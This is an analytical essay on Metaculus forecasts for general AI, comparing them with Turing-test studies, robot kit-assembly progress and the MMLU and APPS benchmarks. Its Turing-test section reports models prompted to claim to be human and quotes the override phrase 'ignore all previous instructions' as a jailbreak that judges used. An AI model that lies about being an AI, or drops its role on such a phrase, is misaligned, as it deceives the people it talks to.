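No published experiment has come close to two hours of conversation with expert judges. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the largest recent one. Its 284 participants, students and paid online workers, chatted with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes and then judged which was human. The best AI systems had a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later round, 205 online workers took 15-minute versions of the test.

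In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a test they ran in Finnish in May 2026. Each of 36 judges sent questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and compared the answers. The researchers expected the model to do badly because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

Earlier experiments were less favourable to the machines. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and paid a bonus when the judge was right. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. They excluded people from computer science and philosophy as judges because Turing had said the judge should not be an expert on machines.

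| Experiment | AI | Length | Judges who identified the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 47% (8% undecided) |
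| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B with persona | 5 minutes | 71% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit; 14 minutes on average | 97% |

With one human and one AI, the pass mark in question 11861 requires at least half the judges to prefer the AI. All four of Jones and Bergen's results meet it. The Finnish result is borderline, since 16 of the 36 judges were wrong and three were undecided. The conversations also included less questioning than their length suggests, because players had to answer somebody else's questions as well as ask their own. The typical judge asked only five questions.

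The prompt strongly affects the result. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human in 36% of Jones and Bergen's games. GPT-4o passed in 21%, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Temtsin and colleagues tested an older model and told it to write formally, in at most two sentences, which may explain why nearly every judge caught it. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits helped the machines in other studies, but game length did not predict whether judges were right in their own study.

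Rahimov and colleagues objected to an earlier version of Jones and Bergen's study because participants took turns as judge and witness and earned nothing extra for being right. They also argue that a machine should never seem more human than people do, so a score above 50% is a sign of a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen answer that people vary in how human they seem to strangers, and a machine can match the judges' expectations better than most people do. The judges also paid enough attention to pick the human over ELIZA in 77% of games. The answer is convincing for short chats with ordinary people, though careless judges probably helped the machines somewhat.

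Longer conversations may help the judges. Among online workers, LLaMa's success rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute ones. The drop could be chance, as there were only about 150 games of each kind. If it is real and every tripling of the time lowers the rate by another nine points, LLaMa would be at about 38% after two hours and would fail. This is a guess from two noisy figures for a 2024 model, and newer models' rates might decline less.

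The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps judges identify AI. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. But in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of AI systems that converse in speech, the judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. None of the speech systems passed. That result is relevant to the general AI condition because its judges can ask for a voice message, although a recorded message is easier to fake than a live call.

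There do seem to be clues for an expert to find. When *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave AI models the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked out the human about 78% of the time, even though it could not ask its own questions. Jones and Bergen's judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its role. Most experts would think of doing this, though few of the judges did.

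Judges can also be confidently wrong about what gives a machine away. In the Finnish test, they took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in only two. Segersven and Henttonen contrast this with an earlier test among rock climbers, where a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats, and participants sometimes mistook the models for people.

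### Would honesty give the machine away?

Developers train chatbots to say that they are AI and to refuse some requests, so a judge might be able to identify one just by asking. One commenter on Manifold's market argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. Another doubts that building such a deceptive system would be wise or easy.

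This claim has some merit. Temtsin and colleagues asked candidate chatbots "Are you a bot?" and rejected any that said yes, even though each already had a prompt telling it to play the game. Jones and Bergen accept that a language model with no prompt would fail for this kind of trivial reason.

They reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. The experiments support their reply. In 19% of the games, judges asked directly whether they were talking to a human, and the models with personas still passed. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT and asked it for a suitable prompt, and the one it wrote included an instruction to claim to be human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Jones calling the test "a game about lying for the models" and adding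 that they seem to be very good at it.

The rules do not forbid lying. Kurzweil's rules let every candidate invent a life story, and Barnett's description of question 11861 lists skill at deception among the things an AI would need.

Refusals are a more serious problem than honesty. A model that claims to be a student from Tampere may still decline to tell an offensive joke or explain how to pick a lock, and an expert with two hours would try many such requests. People refuse things too, so one refusal proves little, but a familiar pattern of refusals could show that the expert is talking to a model. A developer, or anyone else with the model's weights, could remove the refusals with further training. The obstacle is therefore more whether anybody wants to build such a system and pay for a long test than whether it is possible.

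This objection affects the component more than the composite. To resolve question 11861, someone has to test a deceptive system on experts and publish the result. The general AI question can resolve on a developer's credible statement alone, so its system might never have to lie to anyone. Forecasters who take the objection seriously should therefore allow a longer delay for 11861, and some could forecast general AI before 11861 without being inconsistent. One Manifold commenter thinks the bet will most likely end with Kurzweil or Kapor conceding before anyone has held a test.

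## Assembling a model car by robot

The general AI question's second condition is to build a model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, or something equivalent. It is the only one of the four conditions that involves physical work. The condition is lenient in that it requires only one demonstration, sets no limit on time or on the robot's price, and doesn't forbid practising on the same kit. A robot that failed on nine kits and finished the tenth would therefore seem to qualify. The unified-system clause is stricter, and would rule out a factory robot with a fixed program for this one model.

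### What the kit involves

Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* kit has about 450 pre-painted parts, mainly die-cast metal and plastic. The finished car is 55 cm long, weighs 2.65 kg and has working suspension. Agora considers the kit unsuitable for children under 14.

The build has 112 stages. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, the final instruction booklet, covers the last ten in 68 numbered steps, so the whole car probably takes about 760 steps. Some steps only involve finding a part, while others combine several operations. The builder uses a Phillips screwdriver, tweezers, a modelling knife and two-part glue, and has to keep track of several types of screw.

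Many steps depend on force and fit. On the rear wing, the builder presses an end plate into place but leaves a gap of about 1 mm so that the next part can go in. One rod needs a screw that holds it but still lets it move a little. If an upright doesn't go all the way into its slot, the builder widens the slot with the tip of a knife. At a later stage, the builder takes off the shock absorbers, fits a new suspension support and puts everything back.

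Some of the parts are also flexible, which makes them hard for robots to handle because they bend and sag. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 03* includes fuel lines 315 and 245 mm long. In *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 11*, the builder tidies away thin tubes and holds a cable joint in place with double-sided tape.

The number of steps is a problem in itself. If a robot does each step correctly with probability $q$ and cannot repair its mistakes, it finishes the car with probability $q^{760}$:

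| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing the car |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% |
| 99.5% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 93% |

This is too pessimistic, because a robot that drops a screw can pick it up and try again. A robot that fails at 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of its failures does as well as one that succeeds at 99.9% of steps. Developers also need only one successful demonstration. If the robot succeeded at 99.5% of steps, they would need about 45 attempts on average, which is expensive but not impossible. They might also be able to skip most of the last ten stages, which cover extras such as a second rear wing, rain tyres and display stands.

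### The LEGO question

Metaculus appears to have no separate question on this kit or on anything equivalent, so only near counterparts can test the consistency rule here.

The older of two useful questions is Metaculus question 404, *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* Matching a child of about five at LEGO, which needs no screws, glue or tubing, is almost certainly easier than building a 450-part model car that Agora does not recommend for anyone under 14. A robot that could build the car might still fail at LEGO if it were very slow or had practised only on the car, but its developers could probably fix that fairly quickly.

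| Reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO, December 2024 | 15 Jun 2024 | 18 Sep 2026 | 24 Mar 2030 |
| General AI, February 2025 | 10 Oct 2026 | 4 Apr 2030 | 18 Apr 2038 |
| LEGO, autumn 2025 | 28 Apr 2025 | 30 Mar 2027 | 7 Jan 2030 |
| General AI, about 30 October 2025 | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 |

The general AI forecast was later than the LEGO forecast at every quartile in both pairs. Its median was about three and a half years later in the first pair and more than six years later in the second. Even the newest general AI median, 8 November 2030, is later than the upper quartile for LEGO in autumn 2025. The LEGO median would now be later than the general AI median only if it had moved more than three and a half years later since autumn 2025.

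This is a weak test, because the forecast date for an easy task sets only a loose limit on the date for a hard one. The LEGO forecast also looks out of date. Its lower-quartile date had already passed at both readings, so either forecasters thought a qualifying robot might already exist or many had not updated their forecasts for a long time.

Experts have previously been too optimistic about when robots would be able to assemble LEGO. In 2018 Inverse described a survey in which machine learning researchers expected robots without specialised hardware to be able to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions by 2023. In 2026 robots still had trouble with long LEGO builds.

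### The personal computer question

Metaculus question 43263, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, is a closer match. Its median forecast in June 2026 was 13 August 2030.

Building a computer is probably easier than assembling a model car. A desktop has perhaps a dozen main components, with standard connectors and screws, and the builder needs no glue or knife. Pushing cables into sockets in a cramped case without breaking anything is difficult, but the job has far fewer steps.

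The words "commercially available" also make the question harder. A laboratory could build the car once with an expensive prototype, years before any company sold a robot that could build a computer. Requiring a robot to be on sale, safe and reliable can make a forecast much later. In autumn 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about changing a baby's nappy reliably and safely, was July 2041.

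So the car could come before or after the computer, and a general AI median slightly earlier than the computer median (question 43263) would not prove that the forecasts disagree. In June 2026, the general AI median was February 2033, two and a half years after the computer median. The general AI median has since moved to November 2030. There is no later reading for question 43263, but if its median has not changed, the gap is now 87 days.

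A margin that small would be hard to justify if the computer were an exact counterpart. Interpolating between the quartiles of the newest general AI forecast gives a probability of about 48% by 13 August 2030, up from 34% in June. The probability that robots on sale will be able to build a computer by that day is 50%. For both to be right, there would have to be about a 95% chance that, if such robots were on sale by then, a single system could also do everything else on the general AI list. That would mean very little chance of a delay in passing the Turing test or in combining the four abilities. The two forecasts are still barely compatible, because a laboratory demonstration could precede a commercial robot by a year or two.

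The robot forecast may well have moved too. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about robots that learn new tasks from video and cost less than $20,000. Its probability rose from 45% in autumn 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Falling prices probably explain part of that rise, but forecasters also cited progress in learning from video. If the median for the computer moved even a year earlier, the margin would be comfortable again.

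Only 19 people had forecast on question 43263. With Metaculus's recency weights, the newest forecast would get about 14% of the total weight and the newest five would get more than half. One or two people could easily move the median by 87 days, so the margin is weak evidence.

### Other robot forecasts

Metaculus also has a forecast for a "reliable and general household robot", which is less closely related to the car condition. In autumn 2025, that forecast had a lower quartile of 24 April 2029 and a median of August 2032. The general AI question's lower quartile was six months earlier, which is an inversion, although its median was ten months later. If the household forecast has not moved since, the newest general AI median is 21 months earlier than the household median.

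Both forecasts could be right, because the general AI question doesn't require a household robot. A system could build one car under good lighting on a clear table and be useless in a stranger's kitchen. The inversion suggests that many forecasters take the condition literally and expect a single demonstration well before robots become reliable.

Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* is more like the car kit. Despite its title, the market is about what robots on sale can do in December 2030. They must be able to open and assemble most IKEA packages meant for one person to build, though developers may train them specifically for this. The market probability was 40% in November 2025. The general AI forecast from about the same time was roughly 37% by the end of 2030, and the newest is about 51%. Again, the robot task has to work in a product and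 on many different kits, so the 11-point gap between the market and the newest forecast is not alarming, especially since the two sites have different users.

A Manifold market from March 2026 gave a 57% chance that a humanoid robot would unpack a newly released LEGO set of at least 5,000 pieces and build it from the manual before 2030. That would put the LEGO build much earlier than the median date for general AI at the time, but the market had only four traders.

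### What robots could assemble in 2026

Bach (2018), in *Watch a Robot Complete Your Most Frustrating Task*, reported that a robot at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore assembled an IKEA chair in 20 minutes and 19 seconds. The researchers had given the robot instructions on how the pieces fit together, but the car condition requires a system to work from instructions written for people. The same system must also handle conversation and exams.

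By that standard, progress since then has been modest. In February 2026, *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain for the research group Epoch AI, classed assembling IKEA furniture as being at an "early research stage" when the robot has not trained on the particular model it is building. The closest example they cite is a robot at UC Berkeley that holds planks in position while a person drives in the screws. They also found that no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case, even with the components already mounted.

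Robots did better on single operations:

| Robot or developer | Task | Success rate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATL, a battery maker | Plugging flexible cables into battery packs | 99%, according to CATL | One job in a controlled factory |
| A research robot | Inserting four types of rigid connector | 100% | 27 seconds per insertion |
| ByteDance | Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | No other shoes shown |
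| Physical Intelligence | A set of household challenges, including turning a key | About 52% on average | Extra training for each task |

The car condition sets no deadline, so a robot's speed matters little. Its reliability and ability to handle varied objects matter more. Even if a robot matched CATL's 99% success rate on every step of the kit, it would have almost no chance of finishing without repairs. Rivière and Denain stress that few robots have shown that a skill learned on one object carries over to another. Developers could partly avoid this problem by training the robot on the exact kit, which the car condition permits but the IKEA test does not.

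LEGO research shows how far robots can get with simpler parts. Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too* describes a robot that looks at a small structure and copies it, choosing, turning and pressing on each brick with sub-millimetre precision. The company had tested it only on structures of three bricks, all of the same shape. *BrickCraft* (2026) reports much longer builds. Its system divides a digital design into steps, projects each step onto the robot's camera view to show where the brick goes, and runs one of a small set of learned skills. This approach might suit a car kit, which has many similar screws, but the robot would first have to get the plan from a booklet.

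*JARVIS* (2026), published in October, tests this. Its tasks require a robot system to build LEGO structures from a visual manual without added text. The benchmark's own agent uses an AI model to write short programs out of basic robot actions, then checks the results and tries to recover from errors. Across nine models, scores fell sharply as the builds got longer, and the agent had trouble correcting its mistakes. A robot system with these problems on LEGO is a long way from assembling a model car, which takes 112 stages and involves screws, tubes and glue.

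The agent in *JARVIS* also resembles the most likely design for a general AI system, in which a language model plans the work and another program moves the arms. Anthropic has tested language models as supervisors of such motion programs. Supervision made the results worse on tasks that the motion program could already do, though the best recent models recovered most of the loss. The strongest models did help on tasks that the program could not do alone. Metaculus would have to decide whether this combination is one unified system or two programs working together. The combination probably should count if the motion program can handle many kinds of task, since the "unified" clause is meant to exclude collections of narrow specialists.

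There is reason to expect faster progress than the 2026 results suggest. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he "wildly underestimated" simple robots that rely on cameras alone. He had expected turning a key to need a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned it from video. But somebody first has to guide the robot through the task hundreds of times. Doing that for 760 separate steps would take very long, so the robots would need skills that carry over from one step to the next.

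The car still looks like the general AI condition most likely to be met last. AI systems already pass short Turing tests, and the other two conditions require no physical manipulation. The forecasts also suggest this order, since the median date was May 2029 for the expert Turing test (as of October 2025) and August 2030 for the computer (as of June 2026). A developer's statement could still replace a demonstration, but after results like those in *JARVIS*, it would hardly be credible unless the robot had already built something nearly as complicated.

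## The exam and coding benchmarks

The general AI question's last two conditions are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The system has to average 90% on the MMLU exams and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS. The question opened in August 2020, before the MMLU paper appeared that September and the APPS paper in May 2021, so someone must have added these conditions after forecasting began.

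### What MMLU measures

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a test of 14,079 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

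Paid online workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 89.8%, using the scores of the top 5% of candidates in the real exams, and educated guesses where no such scores existed. The general AI question describes its conditions as things that at least some humans can do, but probably nobody could average 90%, because that would take expert-level knowledge of all 57 subjects, including law, virology and econometrics.

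GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, averaged 43.9%. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. The composite originally required at least 75% in every subject, which would have ruled out a model with a high average but low scores in some subjects.

### When models reached 90%

The record accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset was 86.4% by the end of June 2023, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. Google reported 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model that December, using a method that sampled 32 answers to each question. Scores above 90% later became common, which *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives as the reason for building a harder exam.

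Yet Metaculus's component question on MMLU, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open in July 2025. The question, number 5276, opened three weeks after the MMLU paper came out. Its title mentions "competency" but no pass mark. A 90% average alone would presumably have resolved it in December 2023, so the pass mark probably includes something more. That is most likely the composite's original rule, with its 75% floor, because that rule was also worded as a measure of "high competency".

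If so, question 5276 is now harder than the composite's exam condition, which has since lost the floor, and is only a near counterpart.

### Why virology is nearly impossible to pass

The 75% floor turns out to be a strange requirement, because MMLU contains many mistakes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. The experts looked for unclear questions, missing or duplicate right answers, and errors in the answer key. Gema and colleagues then compared ten leading models' scores on all the questions with their scores on the sound ones only. These are the best results in the five worst subjects:

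| Subject | Best score, all questions | Best score, sound questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 60% | 93% |
| College chemistry | 65% | 76% |
| Professional law | 75% | 77% |
| Logical fallacies | 93% | 100% |
| Human sexuality | 94% | 98% |

None of the ten models would have met the floor, since all of them failed virology and college chemistry.

In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had some error, and the answer key was wrong on roughly 30%, so someone who knew all of virology would score about 70% at most. A model can reach 75% only by repeating the key's mistakes, which it might do if it had seen the test during training. Gema and colleagues suspect this sometimes happens, because in professional law and formal logic models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. So if question 5276 does include the floor, better AI alone would not resolve it. Metaculus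 would have to accept a corrected version of the exam, or a developer would have to publish a score that looked suspicious.

A model could also fall below the floor by refusing to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on all the human sexuality questions and 94% on the ones without errors. Flawed questions can't explain a gap that large, because other models scored above 90% on the full set. The model may have refused many of the questions in the first evaluation, or a filter around it may have blocked them.

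The mistakes also make the 90% average harder to reach than it looks. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed. A system that got no credit for those would need 96.2% on the rest to average 90%. The composite's phrase "mean accuracy across all tasks" may mean that each subject counts equally, regardless of size. In that case, the relevant error rate is the one in Gema and colleagues' sample, which has the same number of questions from every subject. Just over 9% of those were flawed, so the system would need about 99% on the rest. In practice, models get some credit on flawed questions, by luck or by memory, which is presumably how several have passed 90%.

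### An overdue component

In the summer of 2025 the forecasts were in the right order:

| Reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (5276), July 2025 | 5 Nov 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | 5 Sep 2026 |
| General AI, August 2025 | 28 Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 |

The general AI median was seven years later than the MMLU median, and even its lower quartile was later than the MMLU upper quartile. This consistency test is very easy to pass, though, because the MMLU median was already about the current date and an unresolved composite question will have most of its probability in the future. A general AI median of January 2026 would also have passed.

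The MMLU forecast was also out of date. An earlier copy of the Metaculus page shows the same number of forecasters, 86, and almost the same three dates, so the forecasters evidently did not react when November 2024 passed without a resolution.

Probability on past dates makes sense only for forecasters who think that a qualifying result already exists. Anyone else should delete that probability and scale up the remainder:

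$$F_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{F(t) - F(\text{now})}{1 - F(\text{now})}.$$

On 28 July 2025, $F(\text{now})$ was 50%. For 5 September 2026, the old upper quartile, the formula gives (75 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 50%. The median therefore moves to that date, more than 13 months later, only because the old date has passed and not because of any news. Using the corrected median makes the comparison slightly fairer, and it was still almost six years earlier than the general AI median, so the order of the two didn't change. By December 2026 the September date had passed too.

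### How APPS scores a program

APPS, short for Automated Programming Progress Standard, is a set of 10,000 programming problems from websites where people practise and compete. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, set half of them aside for testing and sorted them into three levels:

| Level | Test problems | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | Counting the vowels in a string |
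| Interview | 3,000 | Working with trees or graphs, as in a technical job interview |
| Competition | 1,000 | Problems from the hardest school and university contests |

The model reads a description of about 300 words and writes a program in Python. The program then runs on a set of hidden test cases, 21 on average. Under strict accuracy, the measure in the composite, a problem counts as solved only if the program passes every test. For $P$ problems, where problem $p$ has $C_p$ tests,

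$$\text{strict accuracy} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\;\prod_{c=1}^{C_p} x_{p,c},$$

where $x_{p,c}$ is 1 if the program for problem $p$ passes test $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. A single zero makes the whole product zero.

One APPS problem gives a string of digits and asks how many of its substrings are even numbers. In 1234 there are six: 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote a correct but slow program that checks every substring in turn, and it passed all 18 tests. A string of 50,000 digits has 1.25 billion substrings, so if there had been a 19th test of that length, the program would probably have run out of time and scored zero despite passing the other 18. A fast program adds up the positions of the even digits, because an even digit in position $i$ is the end of exactly $i$ even substrings. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021)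 reports that its Codex model often failed because its programs were correct but too slow.

The "top-1" rule, which counts only the first attempt, lowers scores considerably. Codex solved about 4% of introductory problems on the first attempt, and about 25% when it had 1,000 attempts and only one had to work.

Together the two rules are strict. If a model's programs had an independent 99.5% chance of passing each test, they would pass all 21 tests 90% of the time, barely enough for the composite. Real failures cluster in the hard problems, so the standard is somewhat less strict than this calculation suggests.

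### The two coding questions

Metaculus has two questions on programming problems, and neither matches the composite's condition. Question 7398, *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), is about solving coding problems on the first try. The title doesn't name a benchmark, but the question is presumably about APPS, because it opened a month after the APPS paper and uses that paper's name for the hardest level, "competition-level".

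| Reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, February 2025 | 10 Oct 2026 | 4 Apr 2030 | 18 Apr 2038 |
| Competition problems (7398), March 2025 | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Competition problems (7398), July 2025 | 21 Jul 2025 | 5 Apr 2027 | 12 Nov 2029 |
| General AI, August 2025 | 28 Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 |

The forecast dates for general AI were later at every quartile in both pairs. In the summer of 2025, they were more than two years later at the lower quartile and more than five years later at the median. The newest median for general AI, 8 November 2030, is still a year later than the July 2025 upper quartile for competition problems.

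Question 7398 has harder problems than the composite but a lower pass mark. A model that scored 92% on interview problems and 70% on competition problems would satisfy the composite's condition but not 7398's. A model that scored 89% and 82% would do the opposite. The first case is much more likely, because scores fall steeply as problems get harder. So 7398 is probably harder to satisfy, and if Metaculus had forecast an earlier date for the composite than for 7398, that would have been weak evidence of a mistake.

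For the same reason, passing the test means more here than it did with the easier LEGO task. If general AI arrives after AI can solve the competition problems, it very probably arrives after AI can solve the interview problems too.

The other question, *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (Metaculus question 12268, 2022), asks for the best score on the easiest level in each year from 2022 to 2025, rather than for a date. In March 2025 the Metaculus forecast was 91.6%, presumably for the end of that year.

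That forecast still provides a rough check on the forecast date for general AI. A system that solves 90% of interview problems should also solve 90% of introductory ones. Forecasters gave introductory scores a little over an even chance of reaching 90% by the end of 2025, so they should not have given general AI much more than that. They gave it less than 25%, since the lower quartile of the general AI forecast was October 2026.

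### Scores that nobody publishes

Published APPS results are well below 90%. The 2025 survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* lists the results of many academic methods. The best in its table come from CodeChain, in which a model revises its own programs.

| System | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2021 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo, 2021 | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0% |
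| GPT-3.5 with CodeChain | 54.5% | 28.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4 with CodeChain | 71.1% | 55.0% | 23.3% |
| Required by the composite | – | 90% | – |

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and no leading laboratory seems to have published an APPS score for a recent model. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed a top "pass rate" of 81.95% on "intermediate" problems in June 2026. "Intermediate" may mean the interview level, but the "pass rate" could be the share of tests passed, which is a much easier measure. The same site listed a best score of 2.64% under "APPS Interview", so its figures are not very reliable.

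Researchers still use APPS, but mostly only parts of it. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) uses only 300 problems, 180 of them at interview level, because running the full set costs too much. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) tests a small model on 1,000 problems after removing several types of problem. Even a perfect score in either paper could not meet the composite's condition unless Metaculus accepted a sample in place of the full set.

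The models can now solve problems much harder than interview questions. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind on their results at the September 2025 ICPC, a contest for university programming teams. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last one. Gemini solved ten, and the best human team solved 11. Hendrycks and colleagues use contests of this kind as examples of their competition level. The contest allowed repeated submissions, unlike a top-1 test, and OpenAI needed nine for its hardest problem. Even so, such systems seem very unlikely to struggle with ordinary interview questions.

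So current models can probably meet the coding condition, but there is no public record of them doing so. Developers prefer to report new and difficult benchmarks, where a high score still impresses people. MMLU has had the same problem on a smaller scale. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* counts a score only if it appears in a paper or an official announcement from a laboratory. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) points to several techniques that would probably have raised the MMLU record by June 2023, but they did not count because nobody had formally documented their effect.

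Question 12268 has had the same problem. One of its yearly answers, 54.5%, is exactly the score of GPT-3.5 with CodeChain and was probably taken from there. The GPT-4 result was almost 17 points higher, but it may have appeared too late to count or covered only a sample of the problems. The question closed in September 2025, and its final answer was due at the end of that year. Metaculus had still not resolved it in June 2026, perhaps because nobody had an authoritative score to enter.

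A forecast for question 7398 therefore predicts both when a model will be good enough and when somebody will publish the score. The general AI question depends much less on publication, because a developer's credible statement is enough. A laboratory whose robot had just built the model car could also run 3,000 programming problems very quickly. The general AI question could therefore resolve while 7398 or 5276 was still open, even if both forecasts were reasonable.

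Errors in APPS could prevent a 90% score, as they do in virology, but they can also raise scores. Some problems have only two tests. When Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 such problems that GPT-Neo had apparently solved, eight of the programs were wrong and had passed by luck. They considered the effect small because it involved under 1% of the problems with two tests. *Beyond Pairs* reports that the worked examples in the problem descriptions were identical to hidden tests, so a program could pass by printing the expected answers.

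Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the tests never reject a correct program, because many people had already used them on the original websites. That may be too optimistic, since they replaced each website's own judging system with a single one, which could easily mark a correct answer wrong when a problem has several. If the tests wrongly failed correct programs on 5% of interview problems, a system would need to solve 94.7% of the others to reach the 90% pass mark. If the figure were above 10%, no system could pass by writing correct programs.

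If the errors are less common than that, both benchmark conditions are close to certain, and the chance of general AI by a given date is roughly the chance that one system can pass the Turing test and build the car by then.

### How forecasts of benchmarks have fared

All these comparisons use forecasters' dates for the benchmarks, and forecasters have often underestimated the speed of benchmark progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. He checked where each true value fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly, with as many in the top tenth of the distribution as in the bottom tenth.

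They were evenly spread overall, but only because errors in different subjects cancelled out. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. The forecasts were not very good in general. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for comparable questions across Metaculus. Treating every value in the range as equally likely would score zero. Prieto warns that most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results may not describe forecasters today.

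Later results are more mixed. Steinhardt had commissioned MMLU forecasts from Hypermind, another forecasting site, and its users' forecasts were far too low two years in a row. Metaculus did much better. In July 2022, its forecast for June 2023 was close to Steinhardt's own and slightly more optimistic, and the true MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast. In the XPT, a forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) were so cautious that Metaculus forecasters later gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed their 95th percentile.

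The newest evidence comes from a survey by the AI Digest, which asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict the best benchmark scores by the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the results. The respondents were a different group from Metaculus's forecasters. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
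|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Metaculus, final forecast | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| APPS introductory, earlier year | Metaculus | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| APPS introductory, later year | Metaculus | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
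| OSWorld (computer use), 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |

GPT-4's MMLU score had been public since March 2023, so Metaculus forecasters only had to judge whether anyone would beat it by the end of June. This helps explain why their final forecast looks so accurate. Of the two APPS forecasts, which come from different years of Metaculus question 12268, one was too high and the other too low. The largest errors in the table are still underestimates. Some survey respondents expected laboratories to withhold hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, which would have lowered the highest reported score. Epoch AI thinks this expectation is partly why the Cybench forecast was too low.

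If forecasters habitually date benchmarks too late, their forecasts can show false inversions. Suppose they expect a benchmark to be passed in 2031 when the real date is 2029, and correctly expect general AI in 2030. The composite forecast would then look a year too early, although the error is in the benchmark forecast. In the forecasts for questions 5276 and 7398, the component benchmark already comes first, so correcting for this habit would only widen the gap.

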